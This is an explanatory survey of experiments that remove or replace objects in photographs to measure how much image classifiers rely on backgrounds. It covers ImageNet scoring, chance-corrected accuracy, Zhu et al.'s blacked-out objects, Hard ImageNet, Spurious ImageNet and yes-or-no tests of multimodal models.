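# Background-only and foreground-removed image classification experiments

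## What the experiments separate and what they measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tench", "strawberry" or "space shuttle". The label should name the object in the photograph. But objects tend to appear in particular places, such as fish near water and trams in streets, so the background also predicts the label. In background-only and foreground-removed experiments, researchers cut out the object, cover it, or paste it onto a different background, and record how often the classifier still returns the original label.

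### Classifiers, ImageNet and scoring

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a researcher feeds in labelled photographs, computes a penalty (the loss) that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label, and adjusts the weights to lower the penalty. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes the object from its background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new images will improve the score, and that backgrounds are a natural source of these correlations.

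Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted under the nouns of the lexical database WordNet, and specifically the subset used in a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the organisers built this subset. The version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). Each image has one label, even if it shows several things.

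Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-ranked classes. The organisers allowed five answers because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. An image labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to determine which of the two the label names. If the strawberry is cut out and the network returns "apple", that answer correctly names what is left but is scored as an error. Accuracy on images with the object removed therefore measures how well the rest of the image predicts the missing object's label.

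Two kinds of network recur in this literature, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and neither has a step that separates the object from the background. A convolutional network slides small filters over the whole image to detect local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Because the same filter runs everywhere, an object that moves to the left produces the same response further to the left. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, a 2023 thesis, lists this property, called equivariance, among the built-in assumptions that vision transformers lack. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that the network repeatedly updates using the other tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design,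 says the network must learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that an extra token, the class token, draws on all the patches, and the network computes the label from it. A patch of lake in the corner can therefore affect the class token directly, whereas in a convolutional network its influence spreads through successive layers.

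### Where the object ends

The foreground is the set of pixels that belong to the labelled object. The background is every other pixel, including those of other objects. Researchers usually separate the two with a bounding box or a segmentation mask. A bounding box is a rectangle around the object, so it also encloses some background. A segmentation mask identifies the individual pixels that belong to the object.

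ImageNet's bounding boxes come from a competition task that the organisers added in 2011 to test whether programs had learned what the object looks like rather than its context. Crowd workers drew the smallest rectangle that held all visible parts of each object. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8% of the image in the average class, so most of a typical picture is background.

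The "background" of a photograph can contain quite different clues to the missing object depending on whether the object is removed with a mask or a bounding box. A common kind of photograph in ImageNet's class for the tench, a large freshwater fish, shows an angler beside a lake holding his catch across his chest, with his fingers curled over its belly and its shadow on his jacket. A mask that traces the fish leaves the fingers and shadow in the background, along with a fish-shaped gap between the hands. A bounding box also removes most of the fingers, part of the jacket and probably the shadow, leaving a man beside a lake with a rectangle over his chest.

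Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built convolutional networks that add up evidence from small squares of the image, at most 33 pixels a side, so one can see exactly which squares count towards which class. For the tench, the strongest squares often showed fingers in front of something greenish, because people photograph the fish held up as a trophy. In the same networks, the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing to the classification.

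By the definition above, the fingers are background because the label is "tench", not "hand". One can reasonably object that this definition groups different kinds of clues together. Water is a fair clue to a fish wherever fish live, while the fingers are there only because of who happens to take the photographs. The shadow is even harder to classify. The fish casts it, and its outline matches the fish's, so an experimenter who erases the fish but keeps the shadow leaves part of the object's shape in the picture.

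Some researchers divide images differently. For the dataset Salient Imagenet, crowd workers judged whether a visual feature is core or spurious for a class, based on whether it deserves trust, so the division need not follow the edge of the object. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) keeps the cut-out object as foreground but takes its backgrounds from square crops meant to show only one kind of background. This excludes the angler's hands, but it means testing on scenes that nobody photographed.

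Incomplete annotation can leave a whole object in the background. If a picture shows two dogs and the annotators boxed only one, the "background" still contains a dog. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 200 images in each of ten categories and found that 2.1% were missing at least one box. Xiao and colleagues checked their test images by hand and discarded those that still contained an instance of the class after the removal. They did not do the same for their training images, so some of the backgrounds used to train networks may contain a whole animal.

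### Information present, used, and in conflict

One can ask three questions about the lake behind the tench: does it contain anything that distinguishes tench photographs from others, does a particular network use it, and would it outweigh the fish if the two pointed to different classes? The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 photographs, half show tractors and half show trams. Every tractor is in a field and every tram is in a street, so the background determines the label. The example compares three classifiers, each following a simple rule.

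| Rule | Original photographs | Vehicle removed | Vehicle on the other background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the vehicle; if there is none, guess | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Go by the vehicle; if there is none, go by the background | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go by the background | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An ordinary test on the original photographs cannot distinguish the three classifiers. The backgrounds are equally informative in every row because the photographs are the same, but the classifier in the top row ignores them. The one in the middle row uses the background but never lets it override the vehicle. Only the one in the bottom row lets the background override the vehicle, which is the danger people usually fear, and a test with the vehicle removed cannot distinguish it from the one in the middle row.

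Each question needs its own experiment. To learn whether backgrounds contain class information, researchers train and test a new network on images with the objects removed. Accuracy above chance shows that the images contain class information, although some of it may lie in the size or shape of the removed region (mask leakage). A network that doesn't beat chance leaves the question open, because another might. To learn whether an existing model uses the background, researchers keep its weights fixed and remove the object only at test time. A low score is ambiguous, because a black rectangle can disrupt the predictions of a network that wasn't trained on images containing one (missingness bias). To learn whether the object or the background has more influence when they conflict, researchers paste the object onto a background from another class and check whether the prediction still matches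 the object. Cutting and pasting also lowers accuracy somewhat, so a careful experimenter also pastes objects onto other backgrounds from their own class and compares the two results.

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) made part of this separation explicit in *Time for a Background Check!*, a study of 32 networks. They use "background influence" for the predictive power of the background when the foreground is masked, and "background invariance" for cases where switching the background doesn't affect accuracy.

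Real networks also show a gap between the information an image contains and the information they use. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the objects' bounding boxes in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, reached 14.41% top-1 accuracy on these images after training on backgrounds alone, and 3.83% after training on ordinary photographs. So the backgrounds contained a good deal of information that the ordinary network did not turn into correct answers. We can't tell from these two figures whether it had never learned those cues or had learned them but was thrown off by the black rectangles.

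Xiao and colleagues tested networks on background-only pictures from nine broad classes (their dataset ImageNet-9). Networks trained on ordinary photographs of those classes scored between 42% and 46%, while a network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds scored about 15%, where guessing gives 11%. Neither sort of network had seen the filled-in test pictures during training, so the strangeness of the fill is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The network trained on random backgrounds comes close to the top row of the table.

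Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) found the same effect in much newer models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, they used an inpainting program to replace the object with plausible scenery, and six ordinary classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, still returned the absent object's label for 13.3% of the pictures on average. The difference from AlexNet's 3.83% does not show that the effect has grown, because the fill, the images and the networks all changed.

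### Comparing accuracies across different lists of classes

Suppose one network scores 50% on background-only pictures from nine classes and another scores 14% on such pictures from a thousand classes. Random guessing would score 11.1% with nine classes and 0.1% with a thousand, so the second network scores 140 times chance and the first only 4.5 times, even though the first has the higher raw accuracy.

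A common correction puts chance at zero and a perfect score at one. With $a$ for the accuracy and $c$ for chance accuracy,

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

The formula assumes that a classifier gets a share $s$ of the images right without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = s + (1 - s)c$, and solving for $s$ gives the expression above. An accuracy of 50% on nine classes becomes $(0.5 - 0.111)/(1 - 0.111)$, or 43.75%, and 14% on a thousand classes becomes $(0.14 - 0.001)/(1 - 0.001)$, or 13.9%. The correction lowers the nine-class score by about six points and barely changes the thousand-class score.

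Accuracy below chance gives a negative score. The tractor-and-tram classifier that relies on the background scores minus 100% when the backgrounds are swapped, which is fair because that reliance makes it wrong every time. For top-5 accuracy, chance is five divided by the number of classes, which is 0.5% for a thousand classes but 56% for nine.

The correction assumes classes of equal size. ImageNet's validation set meets this condition, but a merged version of it may not. For example, merging the 120 dog breeds into a single "dog" class leaves 881 classes. One divided by the number of classes is then 0.11%, but a program that returns "dog" for every picture scores 12%. When class sizes differ, the share of the largest class is the safer baseline.

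The formula also doesn't account for how similar the classes are, which is the more serious omission. Backgrounds often narrow the choice to a group of similar classes without identifying the right one. If a kennel lawn rules out everything except dogs, a guess among the 120 breeds is right less than 1% of the time, but if all breeds share one label, the answer is always right. When Zhu and colleagues merged the thousand classes into 127 broader ones and kept the same number of pictures, background-only accuracy rose from 14.41% to 41.65%. Correcting for chance, taken as one in 127 for the broader classes, gives 14.3% and 41.2%, so the correction removes almost none of the increase. Much of the difference between 14% on a thousand classes and 50% on nine could therefore come from the breadth of the labels.

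The models' errors also show that they get information about the class from the background. Bersch and colleagues ranked ImageNet's classes by similarity, using the weights of ten trained classifiers, and then examined the wrong answers on pictures without the object. About a quarter of those answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, and across all 35 models in the study the rate was 8.9 times that of a random baseline. Top-1 accuracy, corrected or not, does not capture this, because it counts all wrong answers equally.

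## Networks trained on backgrounds alone

Researchers were separating objects from backgrounds before neural networks became the main method of image classification. In *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories*, Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues (2007) studied classifiers that ignore the layout of a picture. These classifiers find corner-like and blob-like spots, describe the small patch around each as a list of numbers, and compare pictures by their collections of patches. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two sets of examples, then decides whether the picture contains, say, a bicycle. Since the patches come from all over the picture, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much the surroundings contributed to the classification.

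The researchers used photographs from the PASCAL challenge, a competition with four classes (bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people) and two test sets, the second much harder than the first. The photographs had marked object regions, so the researchers could separate patches inside the object from those outside it. They trained and tested a classifier on the outside patches alone. On the easier test set, these patches were often enough to determine the class. On the harder one they were much less informative, and the result for bicycles was close to chance. When the researchers replaced them with patches from the backgrounds of random images, or from a fixed camera pointed at trees and clouds, accuracy fell to chance, as expected.

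The researchers extracted patches from intact photographs and then sorted them, so this method needs no fill. The separation is still imperfect, since a patch centred just outside the object may overlap its edge.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the background did not help classification when the object was present. Classifiers trained and tested on object patches alone did best, ahead of those that also had the original background, and objects with random backgrounds were the hardest to classify. But a classifier trained on bare objects did worse on intact photographs than one trained with backgrounds, even random ones, probably because its training images contained no clutter. The published curves for these combinations cover only the "people" class, which the researchers describe as representative.

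### Blacking out the objects in ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet and neural networks in 2016. ImageNet had bounding boxes for 544,539 of its training images and all 50,000 validation images, and the researchers blacked out every box. This left almost nothing of images where the object filled the frame, so they discarded training images with less than half of their area remaining. They kept 289,031 training images, under a quarter of ImageNet's full training set. They tested on all 50,000 validation images, including those that were almost entirely black.

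The researchers trained AlexNet on these images for 450,000 steps, which is about 400 passes through the reduced training set, compared with about 90 through the full one. A network can memorise images repeated this often, so they set the dropout ratio, the share of units switched off at random during training, to 0.7. On the blacked-out validation images, the network reached 14.41% top-1 and 29.62% top-5 accuracy, compared with 58.19% and 80.96% for AlexNet trained and tested on whole photographs. With the labelled object covered, the network still achieved about a quarter of the usual top-1 accuracy.

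### A measurement of the dataset

To see what the 14.41% measures, imagine an ideal classifier that knows, for every blacked-out image $x$, the probability $P(y \mid x)$ of each class $y$. Its best policy is to return the most probable class, and its accuracy would be

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y P(y \mid x)\right],$$

the average of that highest probability over all images. No network can beat $A^*$ except by luck in the draw of test images, and with 50,000 of them luck accounts for a few tenths of a percentage point. The accuracy of any trained network is therefore a lower bound on $A^*$. The true value could be considerably higher, since AlexNet is an early design, it had few training images, and some of the test images had hardly any background left.

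$A^*$ depends on the photographs, the labels and the method of covering the objects, but not on any classifier already in use. Retraining therefore measures the dataset and does not test whether a particular existing model relies on backgrounds. The result would be 14.41% whether that model ignored backgrounds or used nothing else.

The bound also includes any mask leakage from the black rectangles. Xiao and colleagues criticised the experiment for the biases that these large black patches introduce. A network could correctly answer "tench" because of the lake, the angler's fingers, a second fish that nobody boxed, or the outline of the rectangle, and the accuracy does not distinguish between these sources.

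Zhu and colleagues found signs that the background network had learned to recognize scenery. For each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they collected the image patches that produced the strongest responses. One filter in the background network responded to outdoor scenes common to images of jetties, viaducts and space shuttles. Filters in a network trained on cropped objects were more specific, with one responding to dog faces and another to shop fronts. These examples don't show how much of the background network's accuracy depends on filters that detect scenery.

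A score near chance is harder to interpret, because another network might do better. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports that a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, performed poorly on the dataset's almond-sorting task after training on images with the almonds removed. The paper concludes that the backgrounds offer no useful guidance. The result covers only one network and one training recipe, but it is fairly good evidence because the same recipe gave high accuracy on the original images.

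### Testing each network on the other's images

Zhu and colleagues also trained AlexNet on objects cropped out along their bounding boxes, then tested every network on every kind of image. The table gives top-1 accuracy over the thousand classes.

| AlexNet trained on | Whole photographs | Cropped objects | Objects blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Cropped objects | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
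| Backgrounds | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

The background network scored only 4.26% on whole photographs, even though they contain all the background it had trained on. They also contain an object, which its training images did not, and they lack the black rectangle that those images had. The loss was proportionally smaller for a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on blacked-out images from nine classes, which scored 54.30% on backgrounds and 42.10% on whole photographs.

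The unfamiliar rectangles may explain part of the ordinary network's low score on backgrounds, but the score would probably be low even without them, because training adjusts the weights only as far as this lowers the loss. If the fish is visible and the network already gives "tench" a high probability, the loss is small and learning about the lake can reduce it only slightly. Once the fish is covered, the network can lower the loss only by learning about the surroundings. A network trained on ordinary images may therefore learn little about backgrounds, even if it could learn to use them when nothing else is available.

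An ordinary network may also use the lake only as supporting evidence. Suppose a blurred fish gives "tench" a probability of 40% and the lake raises it to 60%. The lake then determines the answer, but it may be too weak a cue to produce "tench" by itself, in which case a test with the fish removed would not detect its influence.

We also cannot attribute all of the 3.83% to backgrounds. The network trained on cropped objects had seen little background, yet it scored 1.44% on the blacked-out images, fourteen times chance. It may have used the small areas of background inside the bounding boxes, objects without boxes, or the shape of the rectangle. The background network scored 1.69% on cropped objects, although the objects were covered in its training images.

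### Object size

The background network did better on images with small objects, while networks trained on objects or whole photographs did better when the object was large. This is partly because a small object leaves more of the picture visible. The training rule probably contributed too, because it excluded images that were more than half black, and the test included many of them.

Small objects may also belong to classes with unusually informative surroundings. Sehwag and colleagues give the ping-pong ball as an example of an object that often fills less than 5% of the image. When they masked objects this small, most ordinary networks still classified the images correctly. They excluded these images from their study, along with those in which the object filled more than 70%, and kept 31,801 of the 50,000 validation images. Size limits like these can change background-only accuracy even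 when the network stays the same, so studies with different limits are hard to compare.

### Combining object and background networks

If the background adds information that the object lacks, a classifier that uses both should beat one that uses only the object. Zhu and colleagues gave the cropped object to the object network and the image with the object blacked out to the background network, then took a weighted sum of their outputs. Top-1 accuracy rose from 60.82% with the object network alone to 61.75% with both.

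That is a small gain. The object network misclassified 39.18% of the images. If the two networks' successes were unrelated, the background network would be right on 14.41% of those errors, or 5.6% of all images. A weighted sum could not recover all of them, because it has no information about which network is right on a given image, but a gain of less than one point suggests that the background network is mostly right where the object network is already right. The cropped objects also include some background, which leaves less for the background network to add. The result is close to that of Zhang and colleagues, who found no benefit from the background when the object was present.

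Pairing the ordinary network with a "hybrid" network produced larger gains. The hybrid network was trained on cropped objects where boxes were available and on whole photographs otherwise. With the correct boxes supplied at test time, the pair scored 65.63%, compared with 58.19% for the ordinary network alone. However, these boxes give the object's location, which a real user would not know. When the researchers instead used an algorithm to propose 100 candidate boxes per image, the pair scored 60.36%.

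Zhu and colleagues tested whether the improvement came merely from averaging more predictions. They averaged the ordinary network's output over 100 crops of each image instead of the usual ten, and its accuracy barely changed, at 58.08%. This rules out the extra crops as the explanation. But averaging two separately trained networks tends to help even if they have learned the same cues, because they usually make somewhat different errors. A better control would average the predictions of two ordinary networks that started from different random weights.

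### The comparison with people

Zhu and colleagues also showed the blacked-out images to people. Few people know a thousand ImageNet classes, so the researchers used the 127 broader classes from *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) had created these by merging all classes below a fixed level of the WordNet tree. Volunteers familiar with the 127 classes gave five answers for each of 256 images, taking about two minutes per image.

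| | People, top-1 | AlexNet, top-1 | People, top-5 | AlexNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects blacked out | 18.36% | 41.65% | 39.84% | 73.79% |
| Cropped objects | 81.25% | 75.32% | 95.83% | 93.87% |

The researchers concluded that networks put more emphasis on context than people do. The sample is small, but its size does not explain the gap. The 18.36% figure represents 47 of 256 images, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The conclusion has other weaknesses.

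The network had trained on 289,031 labelled, blacked-out images. The researchers mention no such practice for the volunteers, who had to rely on general knowledge. A network trained on ordinary photographs would be a closer comparison. That network scored 3.83% on the thousand classes, but Zhu and colleagues do not report its score on the 127 merged classes. The experiment therefore shows that a network with specialised training can extract more from these backgrounds than people without it. It does not show whether an ordinary network relies on context more than people do.

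The merged classes are also very unequal in size. Huh and colleagues' published list includes broad classes such as "mammal" and "bird" alongside narrow ones such as "key" and "eraser". Of the 127 classes, 65 are original ImageNet classes, each with 0.1% of the validation images. *BREEDS* (2020), which builds its own broader classes from ImageNet, attributes this imbalance to WordNet, whose "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch.

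Xiao and colleagues counted 116 classes of dogs, 35 of other carnivores and 20 of primates, so "mammal" covers at least 171 of the thousand classes. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) counts 410 classes of living things, and 131 of these are birds, reptiles, insects and fish by Xiao and colleagues' figures, which leaves at most 279 classes of mammals. A program that always answered "mammal" would therefore score between 17.1% and 27.9% on the validation images, while 1/127 is only 0.8%.

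The network's 41.65% is still well above the share of the "mammal" class, but using that share as the baseline lowers its chance-corrected score from 41.2% to somewhere between 19% and 30%. This makes the increase over the 14.3% it scored on the thousand original classes much smaller than it first appears.

The volunteers probably could not have gained as much from guessing "mammal". Their 256 images covered all 127 classes, leaving 129 after one from each class. If those 129 were drawn at random from the validation set, "mammal" would be right for roughly 9% to 14% of the 256. If the researchers instead chose two images for nearly every class, it would be right for about 1%. The network's score appears to come from all 50,000 images. A fairer comparison would test people and networks on the same images. It would also either let the people practise on blacked-out pictures with the answers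 supplied or use a network that had never trained on such pictures.

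## Ordinary classifiers tested on images without the object

Most classifiers in use were trained on whole photographs. To measure how much such a classifier relies on backgrounds, researchers remove the object from the test images, without retraining the classifier, and count how often it still predicts the object's label. A correct prediction means that the rest of the image, including any traces of the object left after removal, was enough for the classifier.

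### A forced choice

An ImageNet classifier cannot answer "none of these". It computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}},$$

which add up to one whatever the picture shows. Only the differences between scores matter: if every score falls by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. Erasing a tench from a lake scene may remove most of the evidence for "tench", and the label can still come first because the scores for "toaster" and "school bus" are lower still.

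For an image without the object, the answer "tench" means that "tench" is the classifier's best guess among the thousand labels. That guess is sensible for a classifier whose training images each had one of those labels, and a person who had to pick from the same list might make it too. It becomes an error if someone treats it as a detection of a tench, as a program that counts fish on a river camera would. How much a high background-only score matters therefore depends on whether the classifier will receive pictures that contain none of its classes.

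### Object-free scenes made from ImageNet

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models on ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset they made by removing the objects from ImageNet validation photographs. They started with existing segmentation masks from ImageNet-S and filled the place of each object using MAT, an inpainting network designed for large holes. Automatic inpainting often produced repeated textures, impossible structures or leftover parts of the object, so a person chose the region to remove in each picture, repeated the inpainting where necessary, and kept only scenes that passed a visual check. This produced 1,137 scenes: 558 of nature, 533 of human settings such as roads, tables and walls, and 46 that fit neither group.

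The 13.3% average mentioned earlier is for six representative models tested on these scenes. All 35 models beat chance, and the best reached about 40% top-5 accuracy. BEiT, a family of vision transformers, and ConvNeXt, a family of modern convolutional networks, scored highest, so the ranking does not split by architecture. Older convolutional networks scored lower, as did CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions.

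A wrong answer chosen at random would be among the 25 classes most similar to the right one 2.5% of the time. But models return some classes much more often than others, which could raise this rate even if the background had no effect. To account for this, the researchers kept the models' answers fixed and shuffled the true labels among the scenes 1,000 times. On the real data, 25.48% of wrong answers were among the 25 most similar classes, 8.9 times the 2.86% on the shuffled data. For individual models, this ratio ranged from 7.2 to 10.9.

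The similarity ranking comes from classifiers' own weights, so neighbouring classes may share surroundings as well as appearance. Two fish, for example, may count as similar partly because both classes respond to water. Models also sometimes gave more distant answers that correctly described what was left in the picture, such as the ImageNet classes "seashore" for coasts and "valley" for mountains.

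The scenes are not a random sample of ImageNet. The same masks yielded 12,321 cut-out objects, so probably fewer than one photograph in ten supplied a scene. Rejecting unconvincing scenes tends to favor pictures with small objects, or with objects in front of grass, sea or sky, because these are easier to fill. More of the original background survives in such pictures, which probably raises the score. Rejecting scenes with leftover parts of the object correctly lowers it. Sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

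The 13.3% could therefore be quite inaccurate for ImageNet as a whole, but selection can't explain the whole effect. The models classified about 151 of the 1,137 scenes correctly. Even if they had failed on every other photograph with a mask, their accuracy would be 151 out of 12,321, or 1.2%, which is twelve times chance.

Bersch and colleagues also ran the opposite test, pasting the cut-out objects onto plain black, plain white or a cloud-like random pattern. Accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs, and the choice of replacement background made little difference. The fall combines the loss of a helpful background with the strangeness of a hard-edged object on an artificial surface, and this test cannot separate the two effects.

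The 13.3% and the loss of 12 to 16 points measure different things. The 13.3% is the share of pictures in which the background was enough without the object, while the loss estimates how often the object was not enough without the background. A classifier might recognize a clear photograph of a tench in a lake from either the fish or the lake alone, but might not recognize a blurred bird on a branch from either part alone. In a further experiment, the researchers pasted objects into the empty scenes and found that accuracy fell as the object became less similar to the class the scene came from.

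### Classes with unusually strong cues

An average over ImageNet hides large differences between classes. In Salient Imagenet, people examined the five features that contributed most to each class in one ResNet-50. For most classes, at least some of these features showed the object. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) studied 15 classes for which all five showed something else, such as trees and dogs for "dog sled". The other 14 were howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel.

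The researchers paid crowd workers to draw segmentation masks for these objects. Five workers outlined the object in each of the 750 validation images, and a majority vote decided whether each pixel belonged to it. The researchers then removed the objects in three ways: colouring the object's pixels grey, colouring its whole bounding box grey, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. For comparison, they did the same to images from 20 ImageNet classes that are more typical, including birds, cars and ships, from the RIVAL10 dataset.

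DeiT, a vision transformer choosing among all thousand classes, still returned the removed object's label for more than half of the Hard ImageNet pictures under each removal method, several times its rate on the typical classes. The accuracy of Swin, another transformer, fell from 80.6% on the original pictures to 59.3% when a neighbouring piece of the image covered the object's box. On the typical classes, it fell from 87.0% to 18.5%. The probability the networks assigned to the missing class also fell much less for the 15 hard classes than for the typical ones.

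Moayeri and colleagues also retrained the final layer of two networks to choose among the 15 classes only.

| Network | Original | Object grey | Box grey | Box covered with nearby piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.79% | 84.22% | 80.48% | 81.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.25% | 75.94% | 69.39% | 67.38% |

Chance is 6.7%, and correcting for it lowers the scores in the last column only to 79.8% and 65.0%. But this correction doesn't fully account for how much easier the short list of labels makes the task. If the only labels that go with snow are "ski" and "dog sled", then an image of a slope with people and no dogs is almost certainly "ski". The thousand-class results are better evidence of how networks behave in ordinary use.

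Colouring only the object grey leaves its outline, and a grey patch in the shape of sunglasses on a face is easy to recognise. Greying the whole box around the object removes the outline and lowers accuracy by another four points for DeiT and seven for ResNet-50. It also hides more of the background, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the missing outline.

The researchers attribute the strength of the cues mainly to the objects' size and position. Hockey pucks and swimming caps are small, skis are long and thin, and snorkels appear beside much larger things, such as people and water. Many of the objects are also off-centre, and the standard preparation of ImageNet test images keeps only a central square, which cuts away large parts of these objects. Some of the "original" images lose the object entirely, so a classifier can only get them right from the background. *Corner Cases* (2025)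 similarly finds that background cues in ImageNet are stronger in images where the object is smaller and further from the centre.

Size doesn't account for all 15 classes. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central in their pictures. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that their backgrounds, dense foliage and the uniform grass and dirt of a baseball field, are very easy to recognise.

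They also tried to make the networks less dependent on these cues without retraining them fully. One method adds noise to the background during training to make it a less reliable guide. Another retrains the final layer on a balanced set containing, for each class, 100 pictures in which the associated cues are strong and 100 in which they are weak. Together, the two methods lowered ResNet-50's accuracy with the box greyed out from 69.39% to 63.64%, but also lowered its accuracy on the original pictures by about three points. Most of the dependence remained. One likely reason is that the earlier layers, which the researchers left unchanged, still supplied information about snow and water, and retraining the final layer could only reduce the weight given to it.

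### Unedited photographs with the cue but not the object

Every result so far comes from edited images, and a network might respond to the edit itself. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues instead looked for real photographs that show what usually appears with an object but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

They first had to find out which companions matter. The last layer of a network computes the score for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The researchers took these products for all the training images of a class and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to split the score into separate contributions:

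$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}.$$

Each $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is how much component $l$ adds to the score of class $k$ for image $x$. For "hummingbird", one component responded to feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images. To see what a component detects, the researchers displayed the training images that activated it most. They also altered a plain grey picture to increase the component's contribution. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, they treated the feeder as a cue that might produce the label alone. They screened all thousand classes and found 322 such components in 233 classes.

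Spurious ImageNet is a set of 7,500 photographs, 75 for each of 100 classes, with one cue per class. To build it, the researchers sorted pictures from Open Images, a collection of nine million photographs, by the contribution of the relevant component. They kept a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of four chosen classifiers returned the missing object's label.

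Because of the second condition, this dataset can't be used to estimate an error rate for ordinary photographs, since two classifiers had already misclassified every picture in it. As a partial check, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without using any model to select them. Their own network labelled 21 of the 30 as "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole". So the effect does not come only from the filter, although the sample is tiny and this network is unusually weak, with 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet. When they removed the positive contributions of the components they had identified, the errors fell from 21 to 7, which is good evidence that those components caused many of the mistakes.

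The score for Spurious ImageNet compares the photographs without the object to ordinary validation images that contain it:

$$\text{AUC}_k = P\left(p_k(x^{+}) > p_k(x^{-})\right),$$

where $x^{+}$ is a random validation image of class $k$, $x^{-}$ is a random photograph with only the cue, and $p_k$ is the network's probability for the class. A score of 1 means that every real hummingbird gets a higher probability than every empty feeder, and 0.5 means that the probabilities do not separate the two groups at all.

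| Network | Trained on ImageNet's thousand classes | First trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

These figures are averages over the 100 classes. The networks in the last column were trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, and then on the usual thousand classes. ImageNet-21k has separate labels for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training penalises a network for confusing a feeder with a hummingbird. Nothing in training discourages that confusion when "hummingbird" is the only available label. Training on much larger collections of captioned web images did not produce better scores than ImageNet-21k, so the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

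A network can score high and still make many errors, because the score depends only on which picture gets the higher probability. Suppose a network gives every real quill a 95% probability of being a quill and every page of handwriting 80%. Its score would be a perfect 1, but it would label every page "quill". The ConvNeXt-L in the last column scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures as quills. It scored 0.69 for "puck" and labelled all 75 photographs "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like, because the puck is tiny or invisible in most of the "puck" training pictures.

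Unedited photographs have no fill that could distort the network's prediction, no outline of a missing object, and no box that hides half the scene. Results on them also show that the forced choice is not the only cause of the errors. Some of the feeder pictures that Neuhaus and colleagues display contain bees, yet the networks labeled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

Editing the object out of a photograph produces a matched pair of images that differ only in whether the object is present. This method instead uses separate photographs, and a photograph of an empty feeder differs in many ways from one of a hummingbird at a feeder. With no bird to focus on, the photographer probably framed the feeder larger and nearer the centre, which makes the cue stronger than it was in the training images. The method also tests only the cues that researchers already know about,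 one per class, whereas editing out the object keeps all the surroundings.

### Models that can answer "no"

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in words. A researcher can therefore ask whether an object is present, and the model is free to deny it. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, put yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" to five models, with three wordings for each object. They used two measures:

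$$\text{perception accuracy} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object present}),$$
$$\text{hallucination rate} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object absent}).$$

They computed each measure separately for pictures with and without a particular cue. They call the difference the spurious gap, and it shows how much the cue pushes the model towards answering "yes".

To find the cues, the researchers asked GPT-4 for 32 things that often appear with each object and filtered out unsuitable suggestions, such as parts of the object itself. A detection program then scored every picture for each remaining cue. For each cue, the researchers computed the gap between the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest. They reported only the cue with the largest gap for each object and model. This makes the gaps look bigger than those of a typical cue, because the largest of many estimates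 is usually partly due to luck. A comparison with a random baseline indicated that luck did not fully explain the gaps.

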